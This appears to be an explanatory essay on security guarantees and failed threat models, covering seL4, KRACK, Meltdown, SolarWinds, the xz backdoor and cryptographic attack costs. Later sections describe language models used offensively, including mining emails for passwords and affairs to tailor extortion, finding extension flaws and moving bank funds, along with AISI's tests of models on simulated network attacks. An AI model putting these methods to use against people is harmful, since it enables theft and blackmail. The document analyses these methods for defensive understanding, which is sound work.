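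A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the weapon's detonators. The arming signal can pass the barrier only through a *strong link*, a switch that unlocks for one complex pattern of pulses and locks permanently if it receives a wrong one. Lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce that pattern. A very hot fire could eventually destroy both the barrier and the switch, so designers add a *weak link*, a part that the weapon needs to explode and that fails at a lower temperature.

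Designers then combine several safety systems. If two systems each fail once in a thousand accidents, and they fail independently, both fail in

0.001 × 0.001 = 1 accident in a million.

As with the clinic's layers, a common cause of failure would invalidate this calculation, and Weaver warns that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs. The improvements were also expensive, and as late as 1990 only half the stockpile had them.

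The numerical limits apply to accidents. A separate order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), covers attempts to use a weapon without permission. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes some of the measures against such attempts. Coded locks called *permissive action links* prevent arming without the right code, and at least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Some weapons also destroy their essential parts if someone tampers with them.

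The public rules include no odds for these measures, and some of the requirements are classified. The department asks for features that preclude *or delay* an unauthorized detonation, and remarks that the word "prevent" implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed". Engineers can estimate how rarely lightning would imitate an arming signal, but not how likely a person is to obtain the code, because that depends on whom the person can bribe or deceive. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore doesn't show near-certainty against an intelligent attacker, although people sometimes treat nuclear weapons as an example of it.

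### Why don't engineers prove everything?

Most of these guarantees cover something small, such as a kernel, a cable or a firing circuit. The seL4 team verified 7,500 lines in 20 person-years, or 375 lines per person-year. At that rate, 30 million lines, roughly the size of Linux, would take

30,000,000 / 375 = 80,000 person-years.

The real figure would probably be higher, since every part of a large program can affect many others. Better tools would reduce it, and Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to need less than half the effort of the first. But Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever verify all software to this standard. They advise engineers to verify the parts that can protect the rest, as seL4 protected the helicopter from its camera software.

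The engineers could also state exactly what they wanted, such as "no data passes from right to left", rather than a vague goal like "patients can trust the clinic". In each case, a failure would be so serious that somebody was willing to pay for years of work or accept a less convenient product. A web shop that tried to prove its software correct might well run out of money before it opened.

### Could AI systems have such guarantees?

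*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that they could. Its framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the AI causes only those effects. The resulting claim has the same form as the clinic's: if the world model is accurate, the AI will not cause an effect the specification forbids.

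The proposal compares AI with critical infrastructure, which already must meet strict safety standards. Above some level of risk or ability, developers would have to show that their system is safe, rather than leaving outsiders to show that it is dangerous. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark goes further and says that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But drug companies get their figures from patient trials, which are a weaker standard than proof.

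Sceptics doubt the world model most. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a proof could start from. Even with perfect rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to predict what an AI's actions would do to a human body or a city. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic says one kind of proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

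Supporters reply that the slow adoption of formal methods is a poor guide to the future, because AI will create both stronger attackers and better tools for proof. This reasonably answers complaints about cost, but it doesn't supply the missing biological knowledge. Supporters can also choose easier targets. Tegmark describes a small neural network that had learned to add numbers. His team's automated method worked out what the network was doing, wrote it as an ordinary program and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He calls this a toy example, and addition has an exact definition. The proof applies to the extracted program, so a user gets the guarantee by running that program instead of the network.

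#### Proofs written by AI

Progress has been faster on the work of writing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, which automates less. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Newer models would probably do better, but most of these programs are far smaller than a kernel.

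In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described a larger case in which the AI model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A small checking program verifies each step of the proof, so people can accept it without trusting Claude. This makes writing proofs an unusually good use for an AI that people don't fully trust.

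They do have to read the theorem. If it is only that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, then a program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies it without compressing anything. Someone has to notice that and state the other properties the program should have.

The main specification for the seL4 kernel took about four person-months to write, and the proof took about 20 person-years, so an AI that could write proofs would have saved most of that work. For a general-purpose AI assistant, the specification is the harder part. Nobody has a specification of "does not harm people" that covers medical advice, computer code and political arguments, and automated proof-writing is no use without one.

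Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to build verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Verified software could provide a stronger container for AI. The seL4 proof applies to any program in a partition, including one that a misaligned AI wrote, so under the listed assumptions such a program could not rewrite the kernel or take memory that belongs to others. But an AI is useful only if somebody reads its answers or runs its code, and the kernel passes these on whether or not they are harmful.

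## How do attacks succeed outside the defender's threat model?

The seL4 proofs hold only if the hardware works as its makers describe. In January 2018 researchers announced that most processors in use did not fully separate the programs running on them. The proofs were still valid, but one of their assumptions was false. Similar failures have affected ciphers, isolated factories, Wi-Fi and software updates.

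### Six assumptions that failed

#### Timing attacks on ciphers

A computer takes slightly longer to process some keys and messages than others, and an eavesdropper can measure the difference. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that such measurements could reveal an entire secret key. Designers of encryption systems had assumed that an eavesdropper learns only the cipher's output, and programs for RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two encryption methods from the 1970s, had relied on that assumption for about 20 years.

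Kocher found the weakness by analysis and then tested it on a software library. He calculated that with 250 timings, an attacker could tell a right guess about a small piece of the key from a wrong one 84% of the time. In his trials, the rate was 88.5%.

An obvious repair is to add random delays, but an attacker can average them out with more measurements, and the number he needs grows with the square of the noise. If 1,000 measurements are enough when the times vary by 10 milliseconds, delays that vary by a full second raise the number to about

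(1,000 / 10)² × 1,000 = 10 million.

Kocher thought this was probably more than most attackers could collect, but too small a margin for a cipher. He recommended *blinding*, which multiplies each message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. Blinding adds about four operations to the roughly 350 in the calculation he tested, or about 1%.

Although the repair required little computation, many programs didn't use it. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a key over a local network from a server that used OpenSSL, a popular encryption library. OpenSSL offered blinding only as an option, and common server software didn't turn it on.

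#### Stuxnet

Operators of industrial plants often kept their control systems off the Internet and assumed that outsiders couldn't reach them. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz relied on this isolation, but the Stuxnet worm got in, probably on a memory stick or a contractor's computer, and damaged the centrifuges. An isolated plant still needs new software, spare parts and visiting technicians, and any of these can bring in malware.

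The best-known versions of Stuxnet spread for about a year before a Belarusian security firm identified the program in June 2010, while investigating a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. The security company Symantec later recognised an older version, more than five years after someone had submitted it to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007.

Iran has never published the cost of the repairs, but inspectors' records suggest that it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Microsoft had to fix four flaws in Windows.

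#### KRACK

WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks at the time, came with mathematical evidence of its security. A device and a Wi-Fi router first exchange messages in a *handshake* to agree on a key. They then encrypt each piece of data with the key and a number that must never repeat. Researchers had proved something about each part:

the handshake works as described ⇒ the key stays secret

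the key stays secret, and no number repeats ⇒ the data stays secret

Nobody had proved that the numbers never repeat. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium found that the handshake could make a device reinstall the same key and restart the numbering. Both proofs remained correct, but together they didn't cover the whole protocol. The flaw went unnoticed for 13 years after the standard came out and 12 years after the proof of the handshake. A device could reinstall the key even without an attacker, when radio noise caused a message to get lost.

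Vanhoef found the key reinstallation attack on WPA2 while finishing a different paper. He was rereading code from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat every crash as a security hole, and wondered what would happen if the function that installs an encryption key ran twice.

In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green puts much of the blame on the standards body, the IEEE, which wrote the standard in private meetings, made it hard for outside researchers to obtain, and never described the handshake formally. Green also thinks people avoided analysing the two parts together because protocols have too many possible cases for a human to check. A commenter who often proves that code matches its specification disagreed, writing that combining the proofs would have been easy and that the flaw would have been found if the IEEE had demanded a proof before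 approving the protocol.

Software updates fixed the problem without new hardware, but almost every phone and laptop needed an update. Green guessed offhand that the affair cost the industry tens of millions of dollars. A year later Vanhoef and Piessens found a way around part of the official fix, though it had little practical effect. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, describes the first mathematical model detailed enough to detect KRACK. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and until then nobody had a formal argument that the patches worked.

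#### Meltdown and Spectre

Operating systems rely on the processor to stop a program from reading memory that belongs to the kernel or to other programs. To save time, a modern processor starts executing instructions before it has checked whether they should run, and discards the results if they shouldn't. Its designers assumed that a program could get no information from the discarded work, but that work leaves traces in the processor that a program can detect by timing its own operations.

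*Meltdown* (2018) showed that an ordinary program could read the entire kernel memory of an affected machine this way. Spectre, announced at the same time, makes other programs leak their own secrets. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis*, the two flaws affected almost all x86 processors, the type in most personal computers, from the previous two decades. Several groups discovered the flaws independently, and Kocher was among those who found Spectre.

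The main repair for Meltdown already existed. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains, researchers had designed it to stop programs from finding out where the kernel sits in memory. It removes almost all of the kernel from the memory that a program can address. Linux developers measured a typical slowdown of about 5%, and about 30% in their worst test. At 5%, a company with 10,000 fully loaded servers would need

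10,000 / 0.95 ≈ 10,526 servers

to do the same work. The repair also didn't make the original assumption true. Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019), in *Fallout*, found that data the kernel had recently written could leak through another part of the processor, which nobody had examined for this problem.

The formally verified kernel seL4 also needed a patch for Meltdown. Trustworthy Systems had no final figures at the time, but called the patch's slowdown "non-negligible" and expected it to be worse for seL4 than for ordinary kernels, because seL4 switches between programs' memory more often. A Meltdown attack didn't contradict seL4's proofs, because they assume a processor without the flaw. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the mathematical model includes every relevant leak, though seL4's documentation says "We know this not to be the case."

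Two of the kernel's researchers had warned in September 2017 that nobody could write an operating system free of timing leaks until manufacturers specified how long their chips' operations take. One of them was already working on a way to separate groups of programs more completely, which would have helped against some Spectre attacks but not Meltdown.

#### SolarWinds

A valid digital signature on an update shows that it came from the software's maker and that nobody has changed it since the maker signed it. Many customers took this to mean that the update was safe. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and added their code to an update before the company signed it, so the signature was valid.

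Up to 18,000 organisations installed the altered software, and the hackers exploited their access at nine US agencies and about 100 companies. The first altered updates went out in March 2020. The security firm FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, discovered them in December while investigating the theft of its hacking tools. One early clue was an unfamiliar phone on an employee's account. SolarWinds later found traces of the intruders dating from January 2019.

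SolarWinds spent at least $18 million on its response in the first three months of 2021, not counting what its customers spent searching and rebuilding their networks. The clinic, which installs its supplier's updates without reading them, would have had no defence against such an attack.

#### The xz backdoor

Many Linux systems use xz, a free compression program that one overworked volunteer maintained for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements, and eventually gained the right to publish new versions. Companies and governments around the world were then relying on the honesty of a stranger with a good record. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a *backdoor*, a secret way in, which could have given its owner control of many computers that accept remote logins.

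Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings five weeks after the backdoored version was released. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Most users only had to go back to an older version, but volunteers had to review more than two years of Jia Tan's work. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

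### Had anyone thought of these attacks?

A defender may leave out an attack because nobody imagined it, because it seemed unlikely, or because he knew of it and accepted the risk. In most of these cases people had some warning:

| Case | What people already knew | Main reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Timing attacks | Timing can leak information | Judged unlikely to reveal much |
| Stuxnet | In 2008 a memory stick carried a malicious program into classified US military networks | Judged unlikely |
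| KRACK | Repeating a number breaks the encryption | Unimagined |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Programs that share a processor can leak information through timing | Unimagined by most, but the seL4 team knowingly left timing leaks out of its proof |
| SolarWinds | NotPetya spread through a software update in 2017 | Judged unlikely |
| xz | In 2018 a new maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, let in code that stole bitcoin | Judged unlikely |

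The classification is partly guesswork, because few defenders write down why they left an attack out. "Judged unlikely" is also generous to a company that uses thousands of free packages and has never asked who maintains them. Such a company never imagined the xz attack, just as the clinic never imagined the former husband as an attacker.

Even so, imagining more attacks would probably not have been enough in most of these cases. Kocher writes that experts knew timing could leak data, but that intuition might suggest it would leak only a little. They had thought of the attack but underestimated how much it could leak. Because the seL4 team had recorded its exclusion, it knew which part of its claim to check and already had research under way, but accepting the risk didn't protect the kernel's users from Meltdown.

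### Is Rowhammer an overrated threat?

Defenders can also make the opposite mistake and spend money on attacks that never happen. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, lc gives the example of *Rowhammer*, an effect researchers described in 2014. Memory chips store data as electrical charge in rows of tiny cells. If a program activates one row rapidly, charge can leak from the row beside it and change the data there. lc calls such attacks "completely inexploitable in practice" and credits careful engineers at cloud companies.

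Manufacturers added a defence that monitors memory for rows that a program activates unusually often and recharges their neighbours. But *GPUHammer* (2025) reviews attacks that got around it, first in DDR4 memory and then in some of the newer DDR5. The number of activations an attacker needs in ordinary computer memory has also been falling.

The 2025 Phoenix attack, which *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) lists among recent work, went further. It caused errors in all 15 DDR5 modules its discoverers tested and took full control of a computer with standard settings in under two minutes. All the modules came from one manufacturer, so the result may not apply to other manufacturers' modules.

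*GPUHammer* (2025) extended the attack to graphics processors, which run most AI models. It changed eight bits in an Nvidia card's memory, and a single change was enough to make an accurate image classifier almost useless. Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction, which can slow some AI work by up to 10%. *GPUThor* (2026) then targeted graphics processors with error correction.

lc was therefore wrong that nobody can exploit Rowhammer. The researchers even met lc's own standard by demonstrating working attacks. On actual harm lc has a better case, because no criminal use of Rowhammer has become public in more than a decade. The attacker must already be running a program on the victim's machine, and a criminal who has got that far usually has easier options. But a victim might mistake the changed bits for an ordinary memory fault, and the early warnings may have prevented some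 attacks by persuading manufacturers to add defences. The quiet record fits an overrated threat, a well-managed one or an undetected one.

### Why do defences accumulate?

It is hard to show that any threat is overrated, and Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that the problem is logical. A breach disproves the claim that a system will never suffer a bad outcome, but no observation can prove that claim, because a breach may still happen later.

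Now suppose that an expert says a defence X is necessary:

every system in Y has X.

To refute the claim that X is necessary, a critic would have to find a system that is in Y and lacks X. Plenty of systems lack X, but the critic can never show that one of them is in Y. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but this didn't refute the advice to use a longer one. By contrast, a single successful attack on a system with X disproves the claim that X is sufficient. New evidence can therefore show that a defender needs more defences, but never that any of the existing ones are unnecessary, so defences accumulate.

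A more modest claim, that X improves security, has much the same problem. It could still be true even if users with X suffer as many attacks as users without it. X may be a backup that matters only when the main defence fails. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare to measure. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of people for several years.

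Together, the demands can become impossible to meet. Herley cites a calculation for someone who follows the advice to use a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts. The passwords contain 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits, and remembering which belongs to which account takes another 525. Memorising all 4,525 bits is equivalent to memorising 1,362 digits of pi.

Herley's remedy is to say in advance when a defence should make a visible difference, so that people can drop it if the difference doesn't appear. The history of one password rule suggests that this can work. Many organisations made users change their passwords every few months, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina tested the rule on old accounts and found that, given a user's previous password, a computer could work out the next one within seconds for about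 41% of accounts. In 2017 NIST advised against routine changes, although the researchers had shown only that the rule often failed at its particular job, not that anyone was secure without it.

People also remove defences that are too expensive or annoy users, so there is a practical limit to how many accumulate, even where there is no logical one. But they may drop the most inconvenient defences, which aren't necessarily the least useful.

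*Guarantees in Security* (2024) views the asymmetry more favourably. It compares security claims to scientific theories and even mathematical theorems, which people improve by finding counterexamples. The history of WPA2 fits this well, because KRACK led researchers to build a model that included the missing step. The comparison works better for claims that a system is safe than for claims that it needs another defence, because people can observe counterexamples only to the first kind.

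### How often do threat models fail?

The six cases show that competent people can rely on a false assumption for a long time. The weaknesses in ciphers, Wi-Fi and processors lasted between 13 and about 20 years. Stuxnet (excluding its older version), the altered SolarWinds updates and the xz backdoor went unnoticed for between five weeks and about a year after their release. An attacker's program is easier to notice than a dormant design flaw because it has to act, and may restart a computer or delay a login. These three programs may also have been unusually easy to detect, since the comparison leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

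These cases can't provide a failure rate. Suppose engineers had relied on 100 assumptions of comparable importance over the 28 years from 1996 to 2024. Six failures would give

6 / (100 × 28) ≈ 0.2% per assumption per year.

If there were 10,000 such assumptions, the rate would be 0.002%, but nobody has counted them, and most were never written down. The count of six failures is also inaccurate, because it covers only famous cases that people remember for their surprising results.

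It is also unclear whether a false assumption should count as a failure when it has led to no known losses. The assumption about processors was false for some 20 years, but there are no publicly known victims of Meltdown from before 2018.

Most of the breaches that Verizon and Mandiant investigate begin in ways that a typical threat model already includes, such as phishing, stolen passwords and attacks on faulty software. Attacks from outside the model therefore don't seem to be the usual way that organisations lose data. They may still be common among the most skilled attackers, whose successes are the least likely to become public.

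Engineers could begin to make a real estimate by listing their assumptions in advance, as the seL4 team does, and recording which ones fail. Herley's asymmetry would still limit what they could conclude, because an assumption can go twenty years without a known failure and still be false, as happened with the assumption about processors.

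## What happens when attacks become cheaper?

The assumption that processors keep programs apart was false from the start. Other assumptions start out true and become false when computers get faster or somebody finds a better attack. Any attacker bound that depends on the resources an attack requires can fail this way, so engineers have to keep measuring it, as cryptographers have done for decades.

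### DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's cipher for unclassified communications in 1977. It uses 56-bit keys, so there are about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. Critics argued for twenty years that this number was too small, while officials maintained that reading a single message would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks.

In July 1998 EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, tested the officials' claim by building a machine to search for keys. It cost less than $250,000 and tried 88 billion keys a second. To try them all it would need

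2⁵⁶ / (88 × 10⁹) ≈ 819,000 seconds, or about nine and a half days.

The machine found the key to a contest message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. Computers working together over the Internet had already won two such contests, the first in 1997, but their best time was 39 days. Six months after the machine's success, EFF (1999) announced that a worldwide team had found another key in less than 23 hours.

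Rambus, a chip company, says most of the money went on research and design. A second machine would therefore have cost much less. Even the first could find about 77 keys in a year, at an average of 4.7 days each. Dividing the machine's full cost among those keys gives about $3,200 per key. At that price, DES might still have protected a message worth $100, but not a large bank transfer.

By then NIST was already choosing a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which it published in 2001. AES keys have at least 128 bits, 72 more than DES keys. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a search for an AES key will become as cheap as EFF's search was in

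72 × 1.5 = 108 years.

### SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function that NIST standardised in 1995. A digital signature covers only the hash of a document. An attacker who finds a *collision*, which is a pair of documents with the same hash, can therefore get someone to sign the harmless one and attach the signature to the other. Finding a collision takes about 2⁸⁰ steps for a well-designed hash of SHA-1's length. In 2004 researchers found a method that needed only about 2⁶⁹, which was still too many to carry out.

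In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel estimated when an attack would become affordable, and Schneier, in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, published the calculation. The best attack then known needed about 2⁷⁴ processor cycles. A server supplied 2⁶¹ a year, so a collision would take

2⁷⁴ / 2⁶¹ = 8,192 server-years.

Renting the servers at about $350 a year each would have cost roughly $2.8 million. Walker assumed that the price would halve every 18 months, which gave $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. He concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and that a university could afford one by 2021.

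CIO's *SHA-1 hashing algorithm could succumb to $75K attack, researchers say* explains that browser makers decided to stop accepting SHA-1 certificates from January 2017, based on the falling cost of an attack. In 2015, researchers put that cost at $75,000 to $120,000, well below Walker's figure for that year. Schneier told Threatpost, in *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*, that the forecast had allowed for faster computers but not for better attack methods, which nobody can predict.

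Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first SHA-1 collision in February 2017. The computing cost about $110,000, according to Boot.dev's *SHA-1 was shattered*. Walker's assumptions imply about $275,000 for that year. Schneier (2017), in *SHA-1 Collision Found*, called Walker's forecast "pretty accurate", which is fair for an estimate made five years ahead.

By 2020 the error had grown. Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* cut the work of finding a collision from 2⁶⁴·⁷ to 2⁶¹·² steps, a factor of about 11, and put the price at $11,000, while Walker's assumptions give nearly $70,000. Leurent and Peyrin also carried out a more dangerous attack, in which the attacker chooses how both documents begin. It took 900 graphics processors two months and cost $75,000, though they thought $45,000 would have been enough without some wasted time and high rental prices. The attack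 let them move a signature from a key in the attacker's name to one in the victim's name.

NIST had deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, but Leurent and Peyrin found that people could still buy SHA-1 certificates and that many email programs accepted them. Some people still hadn't switched, even though the forecast had given them enough time.

### Quantum computers

The next replacement is already under way, although nobody can carry out the attack yet. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, the methods that most computers use to agree on keys and check signatures. Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, which are prone to errors, so a useful machine needs a great many of them. The usual estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key was 20 million qubits until Gidney (2025) lowered it to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*.

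Gidney saw no way to get the number of qubits down to 100,000 without changing his assumptions about the hardware, and other researchers soon changed them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a proposal called Pinnacle that would use fewer than 100,000 qubits and take nearly a month, but would need much more complicated connections between qubits. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gave figures of 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for another kind of qubit. These numbers aren't directly comparable, and a smaller machine may be harder to build. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an overview from November, notes that the number of qubits is no longer enough to measure progress, which also depends on error correction, connections and speed.

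A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them when such a machine exists. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until somebody has the machine. The defender is already late if

x + y > z.

If the clinic's records must stay private for 30 years and the replacement takes five, a quantum computer that arrives within 35 years will expose some of them. Signatures are less urgent, because nobody can use a future machine to forge a signature today.

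The US deadlines follow this order. The White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires federal agencies to change how their most important systems agree on keys by the end of 2030, and how those systems sign data by the end of 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. The previous administration had set 2035 as a broad goal for everything. In October NIST published guidance on the transition and warned that the new deadlines "leave little margin" (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish in 2029.

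Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Energy Department, told FedScoop that 2031 was "too late" because adversaries are already recording messages (*Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*). Moving quickly is also risky, because the new methods are younger than RSA and one candidate, SIKE, was broken using an ordinary computer. NIST's guidance therefore allows agencies to combine old and new encryption, so an attacker must break both.

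Gidney supports deadlines even though he doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030. He prefers security "to not be contingent on progress being slow".

### What made these changes manageable?

| Method | First public warning | Standard replacement | First public break |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1970s | 2001 | 1997 |
| SHA-1 | 2004 | 2002 | 2017 |
| RSA and elliptic curves | 1994 | 2024 | None by quantum computer |

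In all three cases, researchers could state the cost of the attack as a number, publish it and correct one another. The attack was still too expensive for most criminals when the warnings began, which gave users a margin of safety. Defenders could also add a very large margin with little extra work, since a longer key multiplies the attacker's work by far more than the user's.

The published estimates also tended to be too high. SHA-1 collisions and quantum attacks both turned out to need fewer resources than estimated, because people improved the methods as well as the machines. A defender who waits until an attack is barely feasible on current estimates will probably be too late.

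### What if each attempt costs ten cents?

Breaking into a company has no single price that researchers can track, because it depends on the company, the route and the attacker's skill. But AI can do some of the work that made attacks on individual people expensive. The attack that succeeded 1% of the time, brought in $500 and cost $10 per attempt lost the criminal $5 per target. If a language model writes the messages and conducts the correspondence for $0.10, the result is

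0.01 × $500 − $0.10 = $4.90 a target.

An attack on 10,000 people used to lose $50,000 and now earns $49,000. It would still break even if only one person in 5,000 fell for it. The criminal no longer has to guess who is worth attacking, so the false positives that used to protect most people hardly matter.

The other restraints may still apply. Suppose the criminal's money mules can handle only 20 of the 100 successful thefts. His profit falls to

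20 × $500 − 10,000 × $0.10 = $9,000.

That is still a profit, but he gains nothing from attacking more people until he finds more mules. He also gains less when banks reverse payments or other criminals compete for the same victims, whatever each attempt costs.

### Tailored attacks on ordinary people

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply a similar condition to criminals who want money:

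value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit.

Attackers have usually had to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and a lot of work on one valuable target. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to let attackers tailor an attack to each of millions of people. Ransomware attackers make the same threat to everyone, but they could use a model to search each victim's messages for what that person would pay most to keep secret.

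They tested this on half a million emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its results were correct, but it cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Another model read each employee's correspondence and correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

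Models could also make it worthwhile to look for flaws in software that few people use. Carlini and colleagues gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The model cost $270, so each serious flaw cost

$270 / 3 = $90,

not counting the researchers' time to check all 54 reports. They judged that this was not yet profitable, because so few people used each extension. Only one developer replied to their warnings and fixed the flaw, so flaws in such software may stay open for a long time.

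In another test, a model that controlled a customer's browser session moved $500 through a bank's website for about $3 in computing. The researchers simulated the break-in with their own setup, and the real bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient. That defence works equally well whether or not the criminal uses a language model.

Carlini and colleagues mainly argue that as models get cheaper, an attack that loses money this year may make money later without any new idea. A small model in their tests was over 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at its launch, and better at finding passwords. Model errors don't protect victims much, because a criminal whose model wastes 10% of its attempts loses only about 10% of his income.

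### How quickly is AI improving at hacking?

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular, well-tested software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since tracked their progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, compares models with human experts using *time horizons*. If a model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, its time horizon at 80% reliability is 16 minutes.

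In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the difference is between

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times.

Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, because both models succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few measurements of how long people took on those. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, which made the models comparable but understated what the newest ones can do.

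AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since a model with a true success rate between about 26% and 88% could plausibly succeed six times.

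The tests allow up to 100 million *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt would cost $1,000 and a completed attack on the 32-step network about $1,700, which many criminals could afford.

But a real attack is harder than the simulated one. The simulated network is small, the model starts with access to it, and nobody is defending it, so the detection time D in the condition P > D + R is infinite. Against a real company, a failed attempt might set off an alarm, and the attacker might not get nine more tries. AISI says its results don't show how well models would do against defended systems, and it is building tests with active defenders.

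Defenders have much less notice than they had for the change from SHA-1. Walker's forecast was still useful after five years, whereas AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time in three months, and by May new models had outpaced the revised estimate.

### Who gains more from AI?

Defenders can use the same models on their own code. Carlini and colleagues mention that Google used one to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built programs to search real software for flaws the organisers had planted. Without human help, the programs found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

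Anderson's example of a program with a million flaws, in which the defender has 10,000 times as many hours to search as the attacker, shows how the balance could change. Suppose AI multiplies both sides' speed by the same factor, and the defender fixes everything he finds before the attacker can use it:

| Speed | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has fixed | Flaws left for the attacker |
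|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

The attacker gains at first, because he finds more flaws and the defender still misses many of them. He loses once the defender has found nearly all of them. The result depends on the invented numbers and on a fixed supply of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones.

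Schneier predicted a similar course in 2021. He expected that AI that finds flaws would eventually favour defenders, because software companies could use it to fix their products before selling them. Until then, attackers could use the same tools on the old software people already run, much of which nobody will ever fix.

AI developers can try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix important software first. AISI expects that access to such abilities may spread, so the restriction gives defenders an unknown amount of extra time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, is building a national defence system that uses AI, but that it may take five years.

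A head start also helps only if people install the repairs, and Verizon's figures show that many organisations are slow to. If AI doubles the number of patches and a hospital's staff can test and install no more than before, the hospital will fall further behind. Attackers can study each patch to find the flaw it fixes, and a model can help them write an exploit for computers that don't have the patch yet. Companies whose products update themselves, such as browser makers, will probably gain much more than a clinic that has to schedule every update around its patients.

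### Have losses risen?

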